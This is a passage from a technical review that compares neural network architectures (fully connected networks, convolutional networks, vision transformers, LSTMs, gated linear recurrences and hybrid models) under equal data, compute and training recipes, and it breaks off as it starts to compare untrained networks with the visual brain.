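In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Gregor Bachmann, Sotiris Anagnostidis and Thomas Hofmann trained fully connected networks on much more data. They pre-trained the networks on ImageNet-21k, a set of about 14 million labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned them on smaller tasks. The networks reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above Neyshabur's deep convolutional network. So on this dataset, data and computation can make up for a complete lack of built-in image structure.

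The gap stayed large on ImageNet, where Bachmann and colleagues' best fully connected network scored 58% with a cleaned-up version of the test labels. In another group's study, a large transformer pre-trained on the same 14 million photographs scored 88.6%. The comparison is loose because the fully connected networks used much smaller images and less computing power. Their accuracy kept improving with scale, so 58% isn't the limit, but nobody has shown that a fully connected network can catch up with a realistic amount of computing power.

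### Attention in place of convolution

The transformer in that comparison comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. A 224×224 image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, and the network turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each attention layer then computes

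$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Three trained linear maps produce the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the patches, and $D_h$ is the length of a row. Softmax makes the entries in each row of $A$ positive and makes them sum to 1, so row $i$ lists how much patch $i$ draws on each patch in the image. In a convolutional layer, the corresponding numbers depend only on the offset between two positions and are zero outside a small window. Attention computes them from the content of the patches, however far apart the patches are.

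The vision transformer gives up locality in its attention layers but keeps a good deal of weight sharing, because it applies the same linear maps to every patch. It also has a trainable list of numbers for each position. These lists initially contain no information about which patches are neighbors, so the network has to learn the layout of the image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared it with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. After training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, vision transformers were a few points behind ResNets of similar size. The order changed when both first trained on JFT, Google's private set of 303 million labelled images. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, and the cost of pre-training as the number of processor cores multiplied by days:

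| Network | Pre-training images | Accuracy | Core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 85.3% | 230 |
| Large vision transformer | 303 million | 87.8% | 680 |
| Huge vision transformer | 303 million | 88.6% | 2,500 |
| Large ResNet (BiT-L) | 303 million | 87.5% | 9,900 |

When both were trained on random subsets of JFT with the same settings throughout, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

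Judging by the table, the transformer needs about a fifteenth of the computation for the same accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the training schedule, the optimiser and other settings also affect such figures. The difference was much smaller in their controlled study, which trained a range of ResNets and transformers on JFT. There, the transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the ResNets' computation to reach the same accuracy.

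The trained transformers had learned some of the structure that is built into convolution. Patches close to each other had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the early layers used information only from nearby patches, while others used information from most of the image. This local attention was weaker in hybrid networks with convolutional layers before the transformer, which suggests that it serves the same function as those layers.

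Dosovitskiy and colleagues sum up their result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias." Their experiment shows that enough data can replace built-in locality. It is much less informative about weight sharing, which the transformer and the ResNet both have. It also doesn't show that transformers beat convolutional networks in general, because the ResNet design used for comparison was already five years old.

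### Training recipes

The ResNet's training was old as well. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started from a ResNet-50 and brought it up to date one step at a time, first in its training and then in its design. Their model was Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and, like a convolutional network, works on coarser and coarser maps. They kept the amount of computation roughly constant and trained only on ImageNet:

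| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1% |
| Same network, new training recipe | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, image cut into 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Each spatial filter reads one channel, more channels | 80.5% |
| Wider middle layers, 7×7 filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions, fewer and simpler normalization steps | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |
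| Swin transformer of similar size | 81.3% |

The final network, ConvNeXt, contains no attention. Of the 5.9 points gained, 2.7 came from the training recipe, before any change to the network. The recipe extends training from 90 to 300 passes, replaces the optimiser, and distorts and mixes the training images. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou worked only on the recipe and got an unchanged ResNet-50 to 80.4% with 600 passes, within a point of the Swin transformer. A comparison that trained Swin with the new recipe and the ResNet with the original one would attribute more than five points to architecture, though most of them would be due to training.

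Recipes matter just as much for transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' base-sized transformer reached about 78% when they trained it on ImageNet alone. A transformer of the same design reaches 81.8% with DeiT, a later recipe for training on ImageNet without extra images. Liu and colleagues compared such transformers with versions of ConvNeXt that, like the vision transformer, keep the same resolution throughout:

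| Size | Plain vision transformer | ConvNeXt at constant resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million weights | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| 87 million weights | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| about 305 million weights | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The two designs perform equally well when trained on 1.3 million images, far fewer than the 90 million at which transformers had overtaken ResNets in 2020. The amount of data a transformer needs therefore depends strongly on the training method. Much of the improvement probably comes from data augmentation, which fully replaced weight sharing in Waber and colleagues' mathematical model.

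Local computation is still more efficient for large images. A 1280×800 photograph has about 20 times as many pixels as a 224×224 one, and the computation needed for convolution grows in proportion. Full attention compares every patch with every other patch, so with 16×16-pixel patches the number of pairs grows about 416-fold, from 38,416 to 16 million. Liu and colleagues attribute the better efficiency of both Swin and ConvNeXt on such images to their local computations. In their tests, ConvNeXt matched or somewhat outperformed Swin as the basis for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

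The comparison between ConvNeXt and Swin supports only the conclusion that a convolutional network does not need attention. It does not test whether locality matters, because both networks have it.

### Equal budgets at large scale

ConvNeXt left open whether transformers would pull ahead with much more data. Liu and colleagues pre-trained on up to 14 million images, where ConvNeXt and Swin remained close (87.5% and 87.3% for the large versions). Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, went to about 4 billion labelled images. They used NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks from 2021, and changed nothing in the design. The transformer results in this table come from other papers, and Smith and colleagues estimated what each training run would cost on the same type of chip:

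| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+, convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14, transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14, transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14, transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

With an extra form of augmentation during fine-tuning, the convolutional network reached 90.4%. The best published NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%, so pre-training added more than three points, while the choice between convolution and attention made almost no difference. Across the amounts of computation Smith and colleagues tried, the error on held-out images fell along a straight line when plotted against computation on logarithmic scales, as researchers had already found for language models built from transformers.

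The comparison is good but imperfect. The transformers had trained on an earlier version of the dataset, with about 3 billion images. NFNets were also optimised for the type of chip used in the estimates and are less efficient on others. Differences of a tenth of a point therefore mean little, but a large advantage for transformers would have been visible.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the most important factors for a "sensibly designed" model are data and computation. They count a model as sensibly designed if it can represent enough functions and if training signals pass through it stably. That definition seems too broad, because fully connected networks can be made to meet both conditions, yet Bachmann and colleagues' networks were far behind on ImageNet even after training on 14 million photographs. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, among architectures that already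 share weights across positions and train well, the remaining differences are small, and data, computation and training method determine the result.

### Which architectures lead now

Transformers are now the usual choice for large vision models. *IBiT* (Giri, 2025) describes them as the established state of the art, but adds that convolutional networks still dominate in specialised fields that have little data and can't make use of large photograph collections. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that vision transformers have surpassed convolutional networks. Neither paper compares the two at equal budgets, so they are evidence of what researchers use rather than of a new advantage in accuracy. Smith and colleagues mention a practical reason to prefer transformers, unrelated to accuracy on photographs: similar components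 can process images, text and other kinds of input.

Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas (2025) come closer to a fair test in *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation*. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks to work out how one image had been rotated and shifted to produce another, and how two cameras viewing the same scene were related. The most useful comparison is between a ResNet with 87.2 million weights and a similarly sized transformer with 86.5 million. Both come from CLIP, which trained networks to match 400 million images with their captions, so they share their training data and objective.

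With plenty of fine-tuning data, the transformer was more accurate at estimating rotations and shifts. With very little, down to 32 examples, the two kinds of network were about equal. This is a milder form of the pattern from 2020, now in a transformer already pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images. Kaya and colleagues also found that transformers coped better when the test images came from a different dataset. Pre-training mattered too, as a DINO transformer trained without labels on ImageNet alone matched or beat the CLIP transformers at estimating rotations and shifts.

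### Adding locality to transformers

If locality helps when data are scarce, building some of it into a transformer should help then too. Giri multiplies each attention weight by a trainable number that depends on the two patches' positions. At the start, these numbers follow a bell curve centered on each patch, so nearby patches count most. The numbers also scale the training signal, so the network learns faster about nearby patches than about distant ones. For 196 patches, the full table of numbers has 38,416 entries. After shifting the rows so that their peaks line up, Giri can approximate it with two narrow tables totaling 3,528 entries.

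The idea was tested on a transformer with 6 million weights, trained on ImageNet from scratch:

| Transformer | CutMix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With locality masks | no | 74.2% |
| With locality masks | yes | 72.2% |
| DeiT, Giri's own run | yes | 71.5% |
| DeiT, published result | yes | 72.2% |

CutMix is an augmentation that pastes a piece of one picture into another. The masked network's headline gain is two points over the published DeiT result, but DeiT was trained with CutMix and the masked network was not. When both use CutMix, the masked network gains 0.7 points over Giri's own DeiT run and nothing over the published result. The table has no row for a plain transformer without CutMix, so its results don't separate the effect of the masks from that of the training recipe. Giri plausibly argues that CutMix interferes with learning local structure, but the listed settings also omit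 MixUp, another augmentation, for the masked network only.

During training, the masks in early layers kept strong local patterns, while those in later layers lost much of their initial locality. Giri suggests that later layers may not need the masks. ConViT, an earlier design by d'Ascoli and others that mixes attention with a trainable preference for certain offsets, scored 73.1% at a similar size. Adding locality at this scale therefore brings a small gain of about one or two points, no more than a change in training recipe does.

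Another approach keeps the architecture and changes only the starting weights. In *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024), Jianqiao Zheng, Xueqian Li and Simon Lucey set the attention layers so that, before training, each one behaves like a convolution with a random filter that picks out a single neighbouring position. Transformers initialized this way did about as well as convolutional networks on small datasets. As in d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment with fully connected networks, training can still move the network away from the local pattern, and the benefit comes from the starting weights. Such results make architecture and weights harder to separate, because a designer can build the same knowledge about images into either.

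Convolution's built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related can also be wrong. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, in which neighbouring squares don't help to predict each other. Attention can learn to give nearby positions less weight, whereas a small convolutional filter takes input only from those positions.

Transformers have a fixed structure of their own that may not suit a task. They alternate attention layers, which mix information between patches, with feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. Kim and colleagues merged the two into a single kind of layer by adding a nonlinear function inside the attention step, so that training can decide how much mixing each layer does. They compared this looser design with the standard one at about 20, 80 and 300 million weights. The looser design was clearly better at the smallest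 size, but the difference became marginal as the networks grew. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap at the smallest size to the rigid way the standard design divides its weights between the two kinds of layer. Whether a strict architecture helps a small network thus depends on how well its restrictions fit the task.

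## Trained sequence models compared: gates, state size, data and scale

An LSTM has more separable parts than a convolutional layer, so researchers can remove one part, retrain the network and measure how much its performance drops. Greff and colleagues did this with eight variants of the standard LSTM, each with a single change.

### Removing one part at a time

The networks had three tasks: to label short slices of recorded speech with one of 61 sounds, to turn pen movements into written characters, and to predict the next chord in chorales by Bach. For each design and task, Greff and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of learning rate, layer size, momentum and input noise. That made 5,400 training runs and took almost 15 years of processor time. They then compared the best 20 runs of each design, so every variant had its own tuning. In this table, "worse" means a statistically significant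 loss compared with the standard LSTM:

| Change to the standard LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No tanh on the cell's output | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | no clear change |
| No output gate | worse | worse | no clear change |
| No tanh on the new candidate | worse | worse | no clear change |
| Input gate tied to the forget gate | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
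| Gates can't read the memory cell directly | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Extra connections among the gates | no clear change | no clear change | worse |

No variant was significantly better than the standard design. Only the forget gate and the output tanh mattered on all three tasks. The tanh may matter only because a standard LSTM can add new content to its cell without removing old content. The cell's value can therefore grow without limit, and the tanh keeps large values from disturbing the rest of the network. If the input gate always equals one minus the forget gate, the new cell value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. Greff and colleagues suggest that this is why the GRU, which ties its gates in this way, works well without an output tanh.

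The study also found that, on every task, the learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test results and momentum for less than 1%. The learning rate's share is this large partly because the search covered a ten-thousand-fold range, which included many rates that were bound to fail. But a poor learning rate could easily hide any of the differences in the table, so comparisons that use one rate for all designs are weak evidence about architecture.

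### How much a forget gate can do alone

In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (2015), Rafal Jozefowicz, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever evaluated more than ten thousand recurrent architectures and found one that beat both the LSTM and the GRU on some tasks, but not all. They also found that starting the LSTM's forget-gate bias at 1 closed the gap between the LSTM and the GRU.

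van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, kept only the forget gate. Their network, JANET, has half as many weights as an LSTM with the same number of units:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1-f_t)\odot \tanh(W_{xc}x_t + W_{hc}h_{t-1} + b_c), \qquad h_t = c_t$$

In practice, they adjusted the second term so that slightly more new content enters than the gate removes. They tested the network on MNIST digits read one pixel at a time, on the same digits with their pixels scrambled, and on recordings of single heartbeats. These are mean accuracies over ten runs:

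| Network | Digits | Scrambled digits | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANET | 99.0% | 92.5% | 89.4% |
| LSTM | 98.5% | 91.0% | 87.4% |
| Simple recurrent network | 10.8% | 67.8% | 73.5% |

The simple network performs close to chance on the ordinary digits, so gating makes a very large difference here, but three gates work about as well as one. This is consistent with Greff and colleagues' finding that the input gate matters for speech and handwriting, because JANET still controls its input through the factor $1-f_t$.

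JANET's success also depends on its starting biases, which follow Tallec and Ollivier's rule. The digit images contain runs of 10 to 20 blank pixels. A cell with the usual bias of 1 would keep only about 4% of its content across ten blank pixels, while one with the longest timescale the rule allows keeps 97% across twenty.

The comparison with the LSTM is less certain than the one with the simple network. All three networks trained at the same learning rate, and the LSTM used the same long-memory biases as JANET, although van der Westhuizen and Lasenby found that these biases lowered the LSTM's best accuracy on the unscrambled digits. They also expected the LSTM to do better at predicting the next word, where every input carries information.

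### Rankings that changed with training

By 2017, researchers had reported better scores for several newer recurrent designs than for the LSTM on standard language-modelling datasets. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retested some of these designs in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), using an automatic tuner to choose the settings for every design, including the LSTM. The standard LSTM outperformed the newer designs, among them a cell that another group had found by automated architecture search. The apparent progress in architecture had come largely from differences in how well researchers had tuned and regularised the networks.

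Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta found a larger effect in *Never Train from Scratch* (2023). They studied the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks on sequences of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements. In one task, the network reads a picture pixel by pixel and must decide whether a dashed line connects two dots. S4 and other linear recurrences, known as state-space models, had done far better than transformers on these tasks. The published averages were about 86% for S4 and 54% for an ordinary transformer, and researchers had attributed the gap to architecture.

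In those comparisons, each network started from random weights and learned only from the labels. Amos and colleagues first trained the networks to fill in or predict missing parts of the input sequences, using only the task's own data. After this pre-training, ordinary transformers matched S4. State-space models also improved, beating the best published result on one of the hardest tasks by 20 points, but the gap between them and transformers became very small.

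A yes-or-no label gives a network at most one bit of information about a sequence of 16,000 pixels, while pre-training it to predict the pixels gives it something to learn at every position. S4 needed this pre-training less because its designers had given it starting matrices chosen to suit long memories. Amos and colleagues found that these structures became mostly redundant after pre-training. As with the image transformers that started out as convolutions, a network can get the same useful bias from its design, its starting weights or its data.

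### LSTMs and transformers as compute grows

Equal training doesn't always make architectures equal. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. They express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the better method reduces the computation needed to reach the same result. If $L_A(C)$ is the loss that method $A$ reaches with compute $C$, the gain $f(C)$ of another method $B$ satisfies

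$$L_B\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = L_A(C)$$

If an LSTM needs 29 days on some machine to reach a given loss and a transformer needs one day on the same machine, the transformer's gain is 29. Earlier work had mostly treated such gains as constants. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain depend on the amount of compute, and in figures revised in 2026 they fit these curves:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

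The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Solving both equations for $C$ at two target losses gives:

| Target loss | LSTM, operations | Transformer, operations | Gain from these rounded fits | Gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | $8.5\times10^{15}$ | $1.3\times10^{15}$ | 7 | 7.9 |
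| 4.4 | $8.4\times10^{17}$ | $3.4\times10^{16}$ | 25 | 29 |

The gain grows because the transformer's exponent is larger. In these fits, the gain is proportional to $C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

Most other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested on a small transformer gained less than a factor of two each:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
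| Normalizing activity before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of the original sinusoidal ones | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Undoing the four changes made to transformers since 2017 (all but AdamW) together lost a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their individual figures gives 3.55. The early and modern transformers also had similar scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, so the modern one's advantage grows little with scale. The step from recurrence to attention was a different kind of change from these refinements.

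This strongly supports reading (b), that the structure decides how much data and computation a trained network needs. But the transformer, which has the advantage, is less specific to sequences than the LSTM. An LSTM processes elements in order, carries a summary of fixed size, and tends to favour recent inputs. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier element and receives their order only through position codes, though it still applies the same weights at every position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern in images, where the network with less built-in locality gained more from scale.

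The eventual size of the gap is much less certain. The LSTMs had a single layer and at most 20.5 million weights, and the largest run used about $10^{17}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight and token. The fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only after $8.4\times10^{17}$ operations, so even the gain of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation. A loss of 4.4 is also poor, equivalent to the average uncertainty of choosing among 81 equally likely tokens.

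Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that moving from an LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain at that scale, and that all the improvements they consider give a 3,360-fold gain together. With the curve held fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger.

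The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage in training. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and found that a second LSTM layer didn't help at these sizes. But they followed earlier practice in cutting off the LSTM's backward signal after 32 steps, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of a sequence. They acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve how LSTMs scale, and that the field spent years learning how to scale transformers.

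### Forget gates in linear recurrences

Recurrent networks have since returned in a form that can be trained in parallel. In *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023) observed that most linear recurrent networks of the time had gates on their outputs but no forget gate that responded to the input, so their memories faded at rates fixed by training. They added such gates, with a learned minimum value that rises from layer to layer, so that lower layers can forget quickly and upper layers retain information for longer.

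On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they compared networks of about 45 million weights by perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would leave a model equally uncertain. Their network reached 24.8, the same as a transformer. S4 and the LRU, two recurrences with fixed decay rates, reached 39.7 and 31.1. But RWKV also has fixed decay rates and reached 25.1, so the forget gate can't be the whole explanation. These networks also differ in several other ways.

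A cleaner comparison comes from DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, whose main difference is a forget gate. Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, who introduced the gated version in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), found that it modelled language better than DeltaNet at the same size. Both store associations in a matrix. Each input produces a key $k_t$, which acts as an address, and a value $v_t$ to store there. As Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write it, the gated update is

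$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$ scales down the entire memory, and $\beta_t$ sets how far a new value replaces the one already stored under the same key. Suppose the memory holds 5 under a key and the next input writes 2 under the same key. A network that only adds would then hold 7. With $\alpha_t=0.9$ and no replacement, as in Mamba-2, it would hold 6.5. With $\alpha_t=0.9$ and $\beta_t=1$, Gated DeltaNet holds 2, and a 5 stored under an unrelated key shrinks to 4.5.

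In Gated DeltaNet, $\beta_t$ controls both how much old content the update erases and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses separate gates for the two, much as an LSTM has separate forget and input gates, and each gate can vary across parts of the key or value. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that Gated DeltaNet-2, at 1.3 billion weights, had the best overall results among several recent linear recurrences, with the clearest gains in finding facts in long texts. Greff and colleagues had found no clear benefit from separate gates in the LSTM. The benefit may be larger in Gated DeltaNet-2 because many associations share one memory, so imprecise erasing damages more of it.

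### Was the LSTM's memory too small?

The matrix also makes the memory much larger. A simple recurrent network with a state of $d$ numbers needs $d^2$ weights to update it, so doubling the memory quadruples the weights. The product $k_tv_t^\top$ avoids this, since a key of 64 numbers and a value of 16 can update 1,024 numbers in memory. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, argue that small states, rather than nonlinear updates, were the main reason LSTMs and GRUs fell behind.

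To test this, they gave a nonlinear recurrence a matrix state:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Z_t &= \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_tv_t^\top)\\
H_t &= f_t H_{t-1} + (1-f_t)\,Z_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $H_t$ is the state, $W$ a trained matrix and $f_t$ a forget gate. A layer runs many of these recurrences, called heads, in parallel. With 84 heads, each with a 64×16 state, the layer's state holds 86,016 numbers, but its $W$ matrices contain only 21,504 weights. A simple recurrent layer with a state that large would need 7.4 billion recurrent weights. Unlike the gates of an LSTM, $f_t$ depends only on the input, so all its values can be calculated in advance. The nonlinear state update still has to run step by step.

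Mishra and colleagues then removed the forget gate, the matrix state or both from networks of about 410 million weights. They measured perplexity on WikiText and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which usually requires the wider context:

| Forget gate | Matrix state | Numbers in the state | WikiText | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1,360 | 33.5 | 302 |
| yes | no | 1,360 | 27.0 | 89 |
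| no | yes | 86,016 | 26.4 | 48 |
| yes | yes | 86,016 | 23.0 | 34 |

They conclude that state size is the main driver of the improvement. That is right on LAMBADA, but on WikiText the forget gate alone helps nearly as much as a state 63 times larger. Each also helps when the other is already present, so a good recurrent memory needs both a large state and a way to clear it.

Another experiment made the state about four times larger, by increasing the keys from 16 to 64 numbers, while keeping the number of weights the same. WikiText perplexity fell from 24.2 to 23.0, and the average score on six tests of finding information in a text rose from 19.8% to 25.9%. State size therefore matters more for looking things up than for predicting ordinary text.

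The same pattern appears in their largest networks, which have 7 billion weights, of which about 1.1 billion are active for any one token. All of them trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

| Network | WikiText perplexity | Finding information |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 17.7 | 19.4% |
| GRU | 14.8 | 25.2% |
| M²RNN | 13.8 | 37.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 13.7 | 41.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.9 | 42.2% |
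| Transformer | 14.9 | 45.5% |
| M²RNN with some attention | 13.0 | 55.6% |
| Mamba-2 with some attention | 13.1 | 55.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet with some attention | 13.5 | 51.4% |

The GRU, a design from 2014, slightly beats the transformer at predicting text, although it had been behind at 410 million weights, with a perplexity of 25.8 against 23.3. One would expect the opposite if the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured kept widening. The rest of the network probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Gundlach and colleagues used one plain LSTM layer, while Mishra and colleagues put the GRU in place of attention in a modern 40-layer network, with normalization and feed-forward layers around it. A large part of the LSTM's disadvantage may therefore have come from the rest of the network rather than the gated recurrence.

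The GRU, however, scores 20 points lower than the transformer on the retrieval tests. A transformer keeps a record of each earlier token and can look up any one of them, while a GRU has to fit everything into one short list of numbers.

Like many earlier comparisons, these are weakened by using the same peak learning rate for every architecture. The transformer also used rotary position codes, while the recurrent and mixed networks used none. These choices could easily cause small differences in perplexity.

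The nonlinear update tracks changing states well, which linear recurrences often fail to do. On a task that involves reordering three objects, M²RNN and the GRU trained on sequences of 128 steps and were still at least 99.5% accurate at 512. Gated DeltaNet didn't learn the task, even with the negative eigenvalues that Grazzi and colleagues recommend. But the nonlinear update slows training. With sequences of 16,384 tokens, M²RNN trains on 4.6 billion tokens a day on eight processors, and the older GRU on 7.6 billion.

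### Recurrent layers next to attention

Developers now often combine recurrence and attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2026) repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, according to its model page. Olmo Hybrid (2026) also mixes linear recurrence and attention. Mishra and colleagues use one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones in the last three rows of the table above. They call this ratio common practice in production models and cite IBM's Granite and AI21's Jamba.

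One reason is that attention's record of past tokens grows with the length of the text, while a recurrent state stays the same size. Each mixed network in the table also scores about 6 to 10 points higher than the transformer at finding information, and about 9 to 18 points higher than its own purely recurrent version. Replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer in such a network with an M²RNN layer lowered perplexity from 13.5 to 13.1 and slowed training by no more than 6%. So gated recurrence adds something to a large trained network that attention alone doesn't provide.

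The choice of recurrence may matter less. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks that alternate full attention with one of six more efficient kinds of layer. Three are recurrences: Lightning Attention, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, Mamba-2, whose forget gate responds to the input, and Gated DeltaNet. The other three are attention layers limited to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. Qiao and colleagues trained these networks at several sizes, on up to 1,000 tokens per weight, and fitted curves to the results.

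All six networks and a pure transformer had nearly identical curves for ordinary prediction error. On long documents, the networks differed considerably after short training, but the differences shrank as training continued. Even a recurrence without an input-dependent forget gate eventually performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet.

To find out why, Qiao and colleagues limited how far back each kind of layer could reach in the trained networks. Limiting the recurrent layers to roughly the last 2,000 tokens made little difference on long documents, while the same limit on the attention layers greatly increased the error. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to detect a fact hidden far back in the text. The classifier's accuracy rose almost entirely at attention layers in the middle of the network. Although the recurrent layers could in principle carry information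 over any distance, these networks had learned to use attention to retrieve distant information.

The choice of layer still affected how quickly attention learned it. Networks with the 2,048-token window were the slowest to handle long documents. Qiao and colleagues explain that such a window already contains most of what a network needs to predict the next token, so training does little to make the full-attention layers use earlier text. Here a more capable component delays learning elsewhere in the network, an effect of architecture that a comparison of fully trained networks would not show.

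These findings don't quite agree with the gains from M²RNN, but differences between the networks could explain this. Half of Qiao and colleagues' layers are full attention, compared with an eighth of Mishra and colleagues', so there may be little left for a better recurrence to improve. Qiao and colleagues' main experiments also stop at 104 million weights, not counting the word vectors.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention*, found another case in which the benefit of recurrence depends on what attention can do. They put either attention or Gated DeltaNet into blocks of different widths, where the width is the number of values the block uses to represent each token. These are the differences in perplexity on WikiText-103:

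| Width of the block | Gated DeltaNet's advantage |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.79 |
| 256 | 2.55 |
| 512 | 1.12 |
| 1,024 | −0.10 |

At a width of 128, attention has only two heads, so it can capture only two kinds of relation at a time. At 1,024 it has sixteen heads, and the recurrent layer no longer has an advantage. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that Gated DeltaNet's built-in fading and targeted replacement of stored information help most when attention has too little capacity. Some of the recurrent layer's advantage in narrow blocks may come from its extra weights, which accounted for about a quarter of the gap in a related comparison.

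The two designs also tied when networks of about 103 million weights were trained on 15 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks, with perplexities of 6.64 for Gated DeltaNet and 6.65 for attention. However, neither test requires much long-term memory, because the WikiText sequences were 255 tokens long and the textbook sequences 2,048, far shorter than the documents for which developers add recurrent layers.

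## Untrained convolutional networks compared with the visual brain

Researchers judge networks by how closely their activity resembles brain activity in response to the same pictures. This comparison also tests reading (a), that the structure already computes something useful before training. Some resemblance would not be surprising, since the convolutional design came from studies of the visual cortex.

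Visual signals enter the cortex at the primary visual area, V1, whose neurons respond to edges and contrast. The next area, V2, is also sensitive to texture. Later areas, including the lateral occipital complex (LOC) and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), respond to whole objects. Researchers record directly from neurons in monkeys, but in people they mostly use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

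### Two measures of likeness

The first measure uses regression to predict the brain's responses from the network's activity. If $x_i$ is the activity of a network layer for image $i$, and $y_i$ is the response of one voxel or neuron, ridge regression finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - b - w^\top x_i\big)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and real responses to images left out of the fit. This is a trained linear readout with brain responses in place of labels, and it can be large. A layer with 2,048 outputs and a brain area with 501 voxels need about a million fitted weights.

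Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, usually fits nothing. It measures how different the activity patterns for two images are, often as

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

and does this for every pair of images, once in the network and once in the brain. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists. Suppose the brain's values are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.8 for cat and car, and 0.9 for dog and car, and the network's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The order is the same, so the score is 1.

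Regression can rely on a few useful features and ignore the rest, while RSA uses all features as they are, so the two methods can give different results. In a comparison of more than 110 networks with mouse visual cortex, some untrained convolutional networks predicted the responses of individual neurons well, but trained features always did better on RSA.

### An untrained AlexNet and human IT

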